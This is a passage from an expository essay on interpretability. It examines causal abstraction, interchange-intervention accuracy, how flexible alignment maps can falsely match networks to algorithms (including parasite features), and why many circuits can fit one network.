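D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))

C = D2

A single four-input gate computes D2, and C copies D2's value. D1 compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. No part of M* compares the second pair and passes the answer on.

M* nevertheless counts as implementing M under the translation

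B1 = D1, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2).

This matches the four combinations of D1 and D2 one-to-one with the four combinations of B1 and B2. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, D1 and D2 are both 0, so B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, as in M.

Interventions are more complicated. To hold B2 at 0 in M*, we have to replace the four-input gate with one that gives 1 when A1 and A2 differ. In our example, D2 and C then become 1, as M predicts. To hold B1 at 1, we fix D1 at 1 and make the large gate compare only A3 and A4. To hold B1 at 0, we fix D1 at 0 and make the large gate give 1 when A3 and A4 differ. Every intervention on M has such a counterpart, and the counterparts combine as hard interventions should. But an engineer would describe them as rebuilding the circuit, since no single wire in M* carries B2.

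Geiger and colleagues regard models related by a translation, such as M and M*, as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up. The algebra of independence supports this, because any two of the quantities B1, B2 and D2 determine the third, and M and M* differ only in which two are treated as basic. If the translation showed that M* runs two algorithms, its own and M, it would also show that M runs two, since it works in both directions.

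We can also ask whether a system implements two algorithms side by side, as a single larger model in which we can intervene on either one without disturbing the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't use their definition in this way, but it gives sensible answers. Such a model of M and M* would need sixteen combinations of values for B1, B2, D1 and D2. The three wires after the inputs in M* have only eight states between them, so no mapping can produce all sixteen. M* therefore implements either algorithm but not the two together. For the voltage gates, this test agrees with the criterion of complete overlap, since a four-band wire passes both and a three-band wire fails both.

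M and M* still differ in how they respond to a cut wire. Cutting the wire from B1 would ruin M, but cutting the wire from D1 would not change the output of M*. Someone repairing the circuit would need to know whether it was M or M*, and permitting every translation removes that information.

### Swapping values between runs

To find out whether a trained network implements M, we need interventions that don't require knowing in advance what its activations mean. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a different input, the source. We make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether its output matches the network's. We used an interchange intervention above when we gave H3 and H4 the values they would have for a different second pair.

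Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. M* gets every answer right, but its IIA is only 50 per cent if we match B1 with D1, use no translation and make all sixteen inputs equally likely. This is because swapping D1 never changes M*'s output, whereas swapping B1 in M changes the output whenever the source has a different value of B1, which happens half the time.

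Geiger and colleagues also built a larger network by hand, for a version of the puzzle with three shapes. This version has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for swapping one comparison, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The network matched the algorithm in every case.

When they trained a network on the same puzzle instead of choosing its weights by hand, they could not tell from the weights whether it used the algorithm. They looked for a suitable rotation with distributed alignment search. This method starts with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. It runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotates back, and lets the base run continue.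 It then uses gradient descent, the procedure that usually trains a network's weights, to adjust only the rotation slightly so that the output is closer to what the algorithm predicts. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs.

The search found a rotation under which the tree-like algorithm was an abstraction of the trained network. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody had found such a match by treating sets of the original neurons as variables. The rotation is much better evidence than a mapping drawn up after one run, because it has to work for a great many swaps. Still, the researcher chose the algorithm before the search, and a more flexible alignment map makes agreement with it easier to find.

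Permitting only rotations is hard to justify. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found that the direction of an activation vector encoded the symbol and its length encoded the symbol's position, so no linear map separates the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large language model, but they don't think this settles which maps to permit.

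### Explanations that predict

If we permit every invertible map, then under mild assumptions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this. For any question about what would happen if we changed part of the algorithm, the map identifies a change to the network that gives the answer, and they think a definition of implementation needs to provide only this kind of control.

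They hold that a true claim of implementation is not always a good explanation. We have usually seen only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. The task itself is often vague. Suppose a child solves the puzzle of the two pairs with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If we explain this by saying the child uses M, we should expect the child to solve it when the second pair is arrows pointing up or down, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, the earlier tests didn't show a general grasp of sameness.

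The same standard separates M from M*. Imagine versions of both circuits that handle three shapes and learn their gates as tables, one entry at a time. Now suppose a fourth shape can appear, but only in the second pair, which creates seven new second pairs. A learner built like M has to learn seven entries for B2, and can then combine them with any first pair. A learner built like M* has to learn a new entry in its large gate for each of the seven pairs combined with each of the nine possible first pairs, 63 in all. Both learners implemented M before the fourth shape appeared, but anyone who used M to predict how the second would learn would expect it to need seven new entries instead of 63.

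There is some evidence that algorithms found inside networks help predict how the networks will behave. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, if a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, the altered task might switch the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Roughly, the models succeeded when they fitted the new input into the algorithm they already had. This supports the use of simple maps, though it doesn't show that complicated ones never help with prediction.

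Prediction is also needed to identify mistakes, which the definition can't do alone. Suppose a network follows M except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. Strictly, it implements a slightly different circuit with the error built in. We would rather say that it uses M and makes a mistake, and it counts as misrepresenting the pair only under that description. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that M may be the better explanation because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the wrong answer as something to correct. Both reasons go beyond matching interventions, and the second is close to Piccinini's appeal to function.

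This approach gives a satisfying answer for the laptop that might be running selection sort or mergesort. The laptop may implement both under some translation, but only selection sort explains its running time. However, the approach replaces the question of which mappings count as implementation with the question of which mappings use parts that are, in Geiger, Harding and Icard's word, "native" to the way the system works. They expect the answer to differ between brains and networks, and from task to task.

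Prediction is also more useful for choosing an algorithm than for counting algorithms. The four-state counter and its even-or-odd description both predict correctly as long as the counter works, but that doesn't mean there are two processes. If further training can teach a system a new version of one task without changing how it does another, we have some reason to think that it does the two tasks separately. But if two algorithms merely share some neurons, training one may also change the other, so a change in both would be hard to interpret.

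We could tell whether the circuits implement two algorithms side by side because they have so few states. A neuron whose activation can be any real number has infinitely many. We can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, and an invertible map based on this idea can turn a single neuron into as many variables as we like. A network therefore always has room for another algorithm if we permit such maps, whereas a layer of eight neurons has room for at most eight separate variables if we permit only rotations.

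## How alignment maps can match a network to almost any algorithm

An invertible map can pack as many extra variables into a neuron as we like, but the variables of an algorithm also have to respond correctly when we swap their values between runs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map can nearly always arrange this. Their theorem gives exact conditions for this result, which Geiger and colleagues accept. It makes five assumptions about a network and an algorithm for the same task:

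1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
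5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

If all five hold, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible map. The match covers every interchange intervention, including those that swap several variables at once.

Sutter and colleagues give evidence for the second assumption, which may seem the least likely because we might expect a network to discard whatever it doesn't need. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely meets this assumption when its weights are still random, provided that we treat activations as exact real numbers. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce almost every word in their vocabulary.

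### A table of answers

Under the second assumption, each layer's activations determine the whole input, so every layer is an input memory in Chalmers's sense. The proof uses the freedom that such a memory gives a theorist.

A network that solves the puzzle of the two pairs might have a layer with two neurons. We can read the sixteen inputs as binary numbers from 0 to 15, so 1, 0, 1, 1 is 11. Our map gives that layer's activations for input n the new coordinates (n, n). The algorithm we want to find first computes B1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and then works out the answer from B1 and the second pair. We can read B1 from the first coordinate, since the first pair matches for inputs 0 to 3 and 12 to 15. The spare second coordinate keeps the rest of the input.

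Suppose we take the value of B1 from a run on input 0 and put it into a run on input 11. The coordinates change from (11, 11) to (0, 11). No input produces this combination, so we may choose which activations it stands for. Both pairs now count as matching, so the algorithm outputs 1. We therefore let (0, 11) stand for some unused activations from which the rest of the network also outputs 1. We choose activations in the same way for each of the 240 mixed combinations. There are always enough unused activations, because the third assumption gives us at least one suitable setting for each output, and slight changes to that setting don't change the output.

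The numbering still works with infinitely many inputs because a coordinate can be any real number. When the algorithm's variables occupy several layers, the proof covers the layers in order, and the spare neurons carry forward the values of earlier variables.

The finished map is a lookup table of answers. Someone has to run the algorithm on every mixed combination to fill it in, so the map fails the condition we took from Aaronson's waterfall, that a mapping must not do the computing itself. The proof also doesn't require nearby activations to have nearby coordinates. As with Putnam's rock, the theorist creates the match by choosing the pairing, although here the match holds for every swap rather than only for one period of time.

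### Two algorithms side by side

The theorem restricts an algorithm's size but not its internal structure. For example, the circuit M has two branches, one for each pair of objects. Another example is a program that sorts a list twice, by selection sort and by mergesort. It returns the sorted list if the two results agree and the original list if they disagree, which can happen only when somebody interferes. This program is a single sorting algorithm, so the theorem applies to it.

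Any network that sorts lists and meets the five assumptions therefore implements selection sort, mergesort, and both side by side. When it implements both, each variable has its own coordinate, so we can change one algorithm's variables without changing the other's. A layer of real-valued neurons always has enough states for these separate coordinates, unlike the wires of M*. So if we allow every invertible map, finding two separate algorithms in a network is not evidence that it runs two.

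### Maps that researchers can find

A defender of defining implementation by causal abstraction could reply that a map may exist but be too hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the puzzle of the two pairs. Each object was a list of four numbers, and the network solved more than 99 per cent of the puzzles.

They tried to match the network to three algorithms. The first compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the results, as M does. The second compares only the objects in the first pair, then does everything else in a single step. The third copies the first object, then does all the comparing in a single step.

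They also tried three kinds of map. With the simplest, they left the activations unchanged and looked for suitable groups of neurons. The second was linear, essentially a rotation. The most flexible was a reversible network, a neural network that can be run backwards to recover its input exactly.

Groups of neurons generally gave the lowest IIA, the share of swaps that produced the predicted output. With rotations, IIA for the first two algorithms dropped substantially in the third layer, which might suggest that the network compares the pairs early and no longer keeps the separate results by then. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave this evidence about where the comparisons happen.

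The same method worked on networks with random weights, which can't solve the puzzle. In the first layer, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, because they break its fifth assumption. But IIA measures only what happens after swaps, and a flexible map can, in effect, learn to solve the puzzle by sending the swapped activations to places where even a random network happens to give the right output.

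The algorithm that copies the first object was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues found that when they trained the reversible network on the usual 1,280,000 examples, it didn't get above 55 per cent even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it got more than 99 per cent of them right. The network was probably too small to store the table of answers for the larger set.

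Measurements of the activations support this explanation. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both comparisons, and about 0.015 apart for inputs that didn't. For the inputs themselves, the distances were 0.085 and 0.16. So the trained network's activations still contained information about which object came first, but only in very small differences.

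This gives some support to the reply about learning. A map of limited size failed to find an algorithm that depends on details the network had nearly erased, so the failure reflects something about the network. But the reply doesn't help with the other two algorithms, since the reversible network learned maps for them quite easily, and reached a high IIA even when the network being studied was untrained. The reply would also make implementation depend on the size of the map and the number of examples, and we would not want to say that a network stopped implementing an algorithm because somebody collected more data.

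### Language models that can't do the task

The results for language models are more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

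Of the models they tested, only the larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though untrained models cannot do the task. It also matched the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models bunch together late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to reach.

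The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network had nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training began. A linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and approached that level only at the end. This is some reason to trust the linear map more, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize that intuition. The linear map's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the linear map too may have done part of the task.

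In another experiment, the map was trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with different names, where its IIA was low. The algorithm depends only on the order of the names, so a map that had located it should have worked on the new names too. At least part of the map's earlier success therefore came from memorising names.

Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but permitting more complex maps raises accuracy while making it less meaningful. There is no agreed way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Interpretability researchers had already met this problem with probes, small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe can also memorise the answers, and Sutter and colleagues report that the debate about how to correct for this was never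 resolved.

### An earlier dispute about linear maps

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, because a table of arbitrary answers isn't a linear function. But linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that affects even rotations and traces it to a dispute that began in 2023.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues considered two perpendicular directions in a network's activations. Activations along the first vary with the input, but this variation doesn't affect anything later in the network. Activations along the second normally don't vary with the input, but changing them would change the output. If we take the direction halfway between the two and replace the value along it with the value from another run, any difference between the runs along the first direction shifts the activations along the second, and the output changes.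 Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, and objected that it relies on a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that relying on such a direction isn't necessarily a fault. For example, a layer might store one bit in two neurons, as (0, 0) or (1, 1), while later layers read only the first neuron. The network then represents the bit along the direction from (0, 0) to (1, 1), even though the second neuron has no effect on later layers. They also argued that some of the illusions might result from the way researchers tested for them. Atticus Geiger co-authored both papers.

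The reply seems right about what Makelov and colleagues took to be the defect. *Parasite Features* instead treats a coordinate as misleading if it joins two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation, whether or not the network ignores one of them.

### Parasite features

The paper's main example is subject-verb agreement. In English, the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, so "the key" takes "is" and "the keys" takes "are". No competent model uses the subject's gender to choose between them. But suppose we copy a language model and add one neuron whose value is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

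We can use two coordinates, the gender neuron's activation and the position along a direction that controls the verb. The verb is plural when the second coordinate is above 0. The singular subjects "the man" and "the woman" might give (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new axis lies halfway between the two old ones. If we replace the man's value along that axis with the woman's, both of his original coordinates increase by 1, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

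This can happen in a real model without an extra neuron. It requires only a discriminative direction, which separates inputs that have some feature from inputs that don't, and a steering direction, along which a large enough push changes the output predictably. The paper calls a feature a parasite if the alignment map constructs it by using the discriminative direction to push activations along the steering direction, when the two are causally independent in the model.

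Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define causal independence exactly, but they give two conditions that they think are generally enough for it:

- The directions concern features of the training data that are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number.
- The directions don't interact inside the model, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary between outputs on the steering direction.

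They add that neither condition is strictly necessary. The first is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns the data rather than the network, and the network may have learned to connect two things that are unrelated in the world. The second, like non-interference between users of a computer, rules out influence in only one direction, so it doesn't establish full independence.

A high IIA can lead us to count too few computations or too many. If a model handles gender and number independently, a parasite feature makes these two processes look like a single variable. Conversely, an unrestricted map can find two sorting methods in a network that may use only one.

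### When a linear map can find one

A theorem in *Parasite Features* states that an invertible linear map can join two directions under three conditions: the feature has a discriminative direction, the output has a steering direction, and the activations are sufficiently well separated.

Suppose that the output changes one way above 4 on the steering direction and the other way below −4, and that ordinary activations lie between −3 and 3. To get from −3 to beyond 4, a swap between the two groups of inputs has to push the activations by more than 7. If the groups are at least 2 apart on the discriminative direction, the map has to multiply that difference by more than 3.5. But a swap within one group must not change the output. If members of a group differ by at most 0.2, and no activation is closer than 1 to a threshold, the multiplier must stay below 5. A multiplier of 4 satisfies both requirements.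 In general, a suitable multiplier exists if

gap to the threshold / spread within a group > (largest steering value + threshold) / distance between groups.

The two directions also must not be the same or exactly opposite. They may be perpendicular, and they may concern unrelated features. A rotation can't scale differences, so a similar theorem for rotations has stricter conditions. In our example, the groups would have to be more than 14 apart instead of 2.

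The proof seems to need one more assumption, that the model's ordinary outputs already match the algorithm's, which is the fifth assumption of the earlier theorem. For a swap between two sentences about women, the proof shows only that the verb doesn't change. The supposed algorithm requires "are" after "the woman", but a competent model produces "is", so the unchanged verb is wrong. In their experiments with gender, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the map to leave the verb unchanged in such cases. A single ordinary sentence would therefore be enough to show that the model doesn't follow the gender rule, even if the swaps suggest that it does.

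The experiments used a map that rotates all the activations and then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this map let gender control the verb in many layers, more strongly than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, it made the intended verb form up to 17 times more likely relative to the original form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached roughly 12 times. Rotations may therefore find parasite features in some real models too, though Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave this open.

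### Carrying the one

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so that parasite feature does little harm. A more worrying case comes from addition. When the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it plausibly has a variable for whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. A published benchmark for interpretability methods includes this variable in a proposed algorithm. If we replace its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

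Earlier researchers couldn't find the carry variable with a rotation. The slightly more flexible map found a coordinate that worked well, especially in layer 20. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then tested whether the same method could make the carry change the answer by amounts other than 10. It worked for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer whenever there is a carry, so success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this coordinate to carry.

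They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that contained the coordinate and let the model continue. Its accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a variation of 0.13, so the drop may be slightly more than chance, but it is tiny. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that never carried would get nearly half of all sums wrong.

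A third check was to move activations to many points in this subspace and record the effect on the output. For a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the activations for sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the carry, the activations for the two groups of sums lay side by side in a region where the output stayed the same, and the answer went up or down only when the activations moved at right angles to the line between the groups. The map had combined one direction that distinguished the groups with another that changed the answer.

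This doesn't show that Llama has no variable for the carry. It presumably tracks carries somehow, since it nearly always adds correctly, and it may store them in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

### What each safeguard can catch

There are reasons to prefer linear maps besides avoiding the theorem. Geiger and colleagues mention an argument from neuroscience that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear map can extract. A representation that seems non-linear may also turn out to be linear. Researchers first reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but others later found the board with linear methods. Some small networks do store variables non-linearly, though, such as the one we saw that used a vector's length for position. If we permit only linear maps, we assume that a network stores its variables linearly,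 so the search can't test whether it does. The carry example shows that false matches are still possible under this assumption.

A penalty for complex maps would be more flexible. It resembles Tomasik's proposal to give less weight to mappings with long descriptions, and it would count heavily against a table of answers. It would hardly affect the parasite features, because the extra step after the rotation is only a two-by-two matrix. The size of the penalty would also be arbitrary. Reporting how accuracy rises with map complexity, before and after training, seems more informative. On the puzzle of the two pairs, the maps needed for a good match became simpler as the network learned, and a single score for the most flexible map would not have shown this.

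Untrained networks make a good control for flexible maps. If a map matches an algorithm to a random network as well as to a trained one, as happened with the names, its success is no evidence of what the trained model learned. But this control probably wouldn't catch most parasite features, since a random network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably turns "is" into "are". For those, a better control is to use the same map to look for an absurd algorithm in the same trained model, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did by making the carry add 7.

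Testing on new examples also catches only some errors. It exposed the map that had memorised names, but in another experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a linear map made a review's sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, and the effect carried over to nouns and adjectives not used to fit the map. When the swap was meant to change the sentiment, it made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label. A parasite feature joins directions that are real features of the model, so there is no reason for it to fail on new words.

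Removing a subspace (ablation) is the most direct way to test whether a model depends on it. Like cutting a wire in M or M*, ablation reveals a difference that permissive translations hide. But later parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the removed part was unused.

This limitation is a particular problem when testing whether a network runs two algorithms. Suppose a network computed its answers by two separate routes, either of which was enough. Removing either route alone would barely change its accuracy, so each would look as unused as the false carry. Distinguishing a spare route from an unused direction would require removing both routes together and checking whether the network failed.

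## Several algorithms that fit the same small network

Some networks are small enough that we can try every algorithm they might implement. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on logic functions and listed every explanation that met the field's usual standards, to see whether those standards lead to a single answer.

Researchers look for explanations in two ways. Some start from the network. They find a circuit, meaning a set of neurons and connections that still does the task when the rest of the network is disabled, and then work out which logic gate each neuron in it computes. Others start from an algorithm, look for neurons that match its variables, and check the match with IIA.

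For one network that computed XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, that were perfect (every swap gave the predicted output) and minimal (they used no unnecessary neurons). XOR has only four possible inputs, so all these explanations cover very little behaviour. Méloux and colleagues could list all of their mappings, whereas there are infinitely many of the unrestricted maps described in the last section, so those maps aren't the cause of the large counts.

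### Two ways to compute XOR

One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

E = A OR B

N = A NAND B

output = E AND N

Another is to check whether A alone is 1 or B alone is 1:

F = A AND (NOT B)

G = B AND (NOT A)

output = F OR G

Call these the "not-both" algorithm and the "one-alone" algorithm.

| A, B | E, N | F, G | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
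| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network matches both algorithms. The two are independent only if their intermediate values can occur in every combination. E and N take three pairs of values, and so do F and G, which makes nine combinations. Only four occur, because there are only four inputs.

But we can't learn anything from this failure, because no system could pass. Even if an engineer built the two algorithms on separate chips and sent the same A and B to both, the same five combinations would be missing. Like the two lamps with separate batteries that somebody switched on together, the chips work independently but share a cause. If we only vary the inputs, we can't use the requirement to judge whether two algorithms are independent when the same inputs fix all their values.

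To tell whether a system runs two computations or one, we have to set some of the values by hand. On the two chips, we could hold E at 0 while F stays at 1. In a network, whether we can do this depends on where the values are. Méloux and colleagues give an example of two XOR formulas that use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. If we swap 0 and 1 on the neurons for E and N, for instance, then E becomes NOR, N becomes AND, and the output is the NOR of the two. Changing E always changes its NOR counterpart too, so the two formulas describe one computation.

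If E, N, F and G each have their own two-state neuron, and the output depends on these four neurons alone, the network can't match both algorithms perfectly. With the input 1, 1, the four values are 1, 0, 0, 0, and changing N to 1 should give an output of 1 under the not-both algorithm. With the input 1, 0, the values are 1, 1, 1, 0, and changing F to 0 should give an output of 0 under the one-alone algorithm. But both changes leave the neurons at 1, 1, 0, 0, so the output has to be the same in both cases.

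If a simple network matches both algorithms perfectly, the algorithms most likely share neurons rather than run side by side. There may be exceptions, because real neurons have more than two states. Still, a perfect score for each algorithm separately seems to be slight evidence against the network running both.

A network doesn't have to match both algorithms at all. Take a hidden layer of two neurons,

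U = ReLU(A + B), V = ReLU(A + B − 1),

and let the output be 1 when U − 2V is above 0.5. This matches the not-both algorithm if E is 1 when U is at least 1, and N is 1 when V is 0. But the inputs 0, 1 and 1, 0 produce exactly the same activations, so no map, however flexible, can recover F and G from this layer. If we use U = ReLU(A − B) and V = ReLU(B − A) instead, and let the output be 1 when U + V is above 0.5, the network matches the one-alone algorithm. It can't match the not-both algorithm at that layer because it no longer distinguishes 0, 0 from 1, 1. How many algorithms fit a network therefore depends partly on how much information it keeps that it doesn't need.

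### What the counts measure

A network can have many circuits but few mechanisms. If it still works without any combination of six particular connections, it has at least 2⁶ = 64 circuits. Similarly, if we can swap 0 and 1 on each of a circuit's six inner neurons, every interpretation comes in 64 versions.

This would also explain why the counts grow so fast. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for one strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits in a larger network that recognises digits.

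The number of explanations fell, however, when a network learned several gates at once. I find this the most useful result for counting computations. A network that outputs both the XOR and the AND of its inputs does more than one that outputs only the XOR, yet we should expect it to have fewer explanations, presumably because it has fewer spare neurons. So the number of explanations that fit a network can't be the number of computations it runs, and one may even fall as the other rises.

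### Many circuits for one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same effect in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model reads a list of unrelated words, and when the start of the list appears again, it has to continue with the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed all four. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total. Their method removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output.

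Connections found only in one band's circuits, such as those for rare words, also helped with the other bands. In the largest model, two circuits for different bands had on average only 37 per cent of their combined connections in common, and many connections appeared in the circuits for just one band. Makou and colleagues tested whether these connections helped mostly with their own band by adding them to the core of connections that all five conditions shared. The band-specific connections achieved nothing by themselves. Added to the core in the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit carried over. In the smallest model, the figure was 81 per cent.

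Other tests supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Swapping activations between bands worked at least 94 per cent of the time in these models, almost as often as swapping within a band. In the largest model, even three circuits for the same band shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their connections, yet each worked on the others' test data. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

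A test that never finds a difference would prove little, so Makou and colleagues also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first word of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six models, disabling the attention heads (the components that move information between words) in the later layers ruined copying but not answering from the table, while disabling the other main components in those layers ruined only answering from the table. In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and circuits for different rules by 21 per cent. More importantly, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other.

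The circuits for common and rare words are probably one mechanism that the method extracted in different ways. When any of several connections would work, the method has to drop some of them, and a small change in the input can determine which. Makou and colleagues are careful not to claim that the model itself contains several independent routes for copying. Their results are consistent with that, but establishing it would have required disabling several circuits together.

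In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that differences between circuits are so harmless. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Ann and Ben, varying seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. All the options came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. The most common description placed the mechanism in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

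Mahale also checked whether the circuits were right about the same sentences, using Makou and colleagues' measures. Two circuits agreed 60 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable, so they can't be one mechanism described in different words.

Mahale's result is a fair warning about using circuits as evidence, but I don't think it refutes Makou and colleagues. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the 32,491 connections. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on circuit size, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Two circuits that mostly guess will disagree at random whatever the full model does. The circuits from the four larger Pythia models all kept at least 80 per cent of their model's accuracy. But kappa stayed low even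 among Mahale's larger circuits, so their few errors fell on different sentences. A single shared mechanism doesn't obviously explain that.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

If many explanations fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how either one works. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

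This gives sensible results for XOR. Formulas that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 are equivalent, but the not-both and one-alone algorithms aren't, because each of our two-neuron networks implements one without the other. For networks that lose no information, allowing every map would make these two algorithms equivalent too, so the principle still needs a limit on which maps are allowed.

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's test, Congruity, compares two networks using a sample of implementations. It makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit, then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the two networks are alike, a network's own variant will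 be closer only about half the time, and the score will be near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. On the task about Ann and Ben, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected.

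The score of 0.43 suggests that two algorithms can be the same to a degree, which seems right for two sorting methods. A more serious difficulty is that whoever runs the test must know which parts of a network the algorithm doesn't use. In a network with 85 perfect circuits, a part outside one circuit may well belong to another. Changing that part could leave one algorithm intact and destroy a second that the network was also running. The test is therefore better for comparing two networks than for finding two algorithms in one.

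### Do we need a single explanation?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. This is partly right. All 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network give the right output for all four inputs, so anyone who only wants to predict the output can use the simplest one. But the interpretations differ in what they imply about a damaged network. If a circuit leaves out a spare connection, we can't tell from it that the network would survive losing the main one. To count computations, we don't need a unique explanation, but we do need to know which explanations describe the same process.

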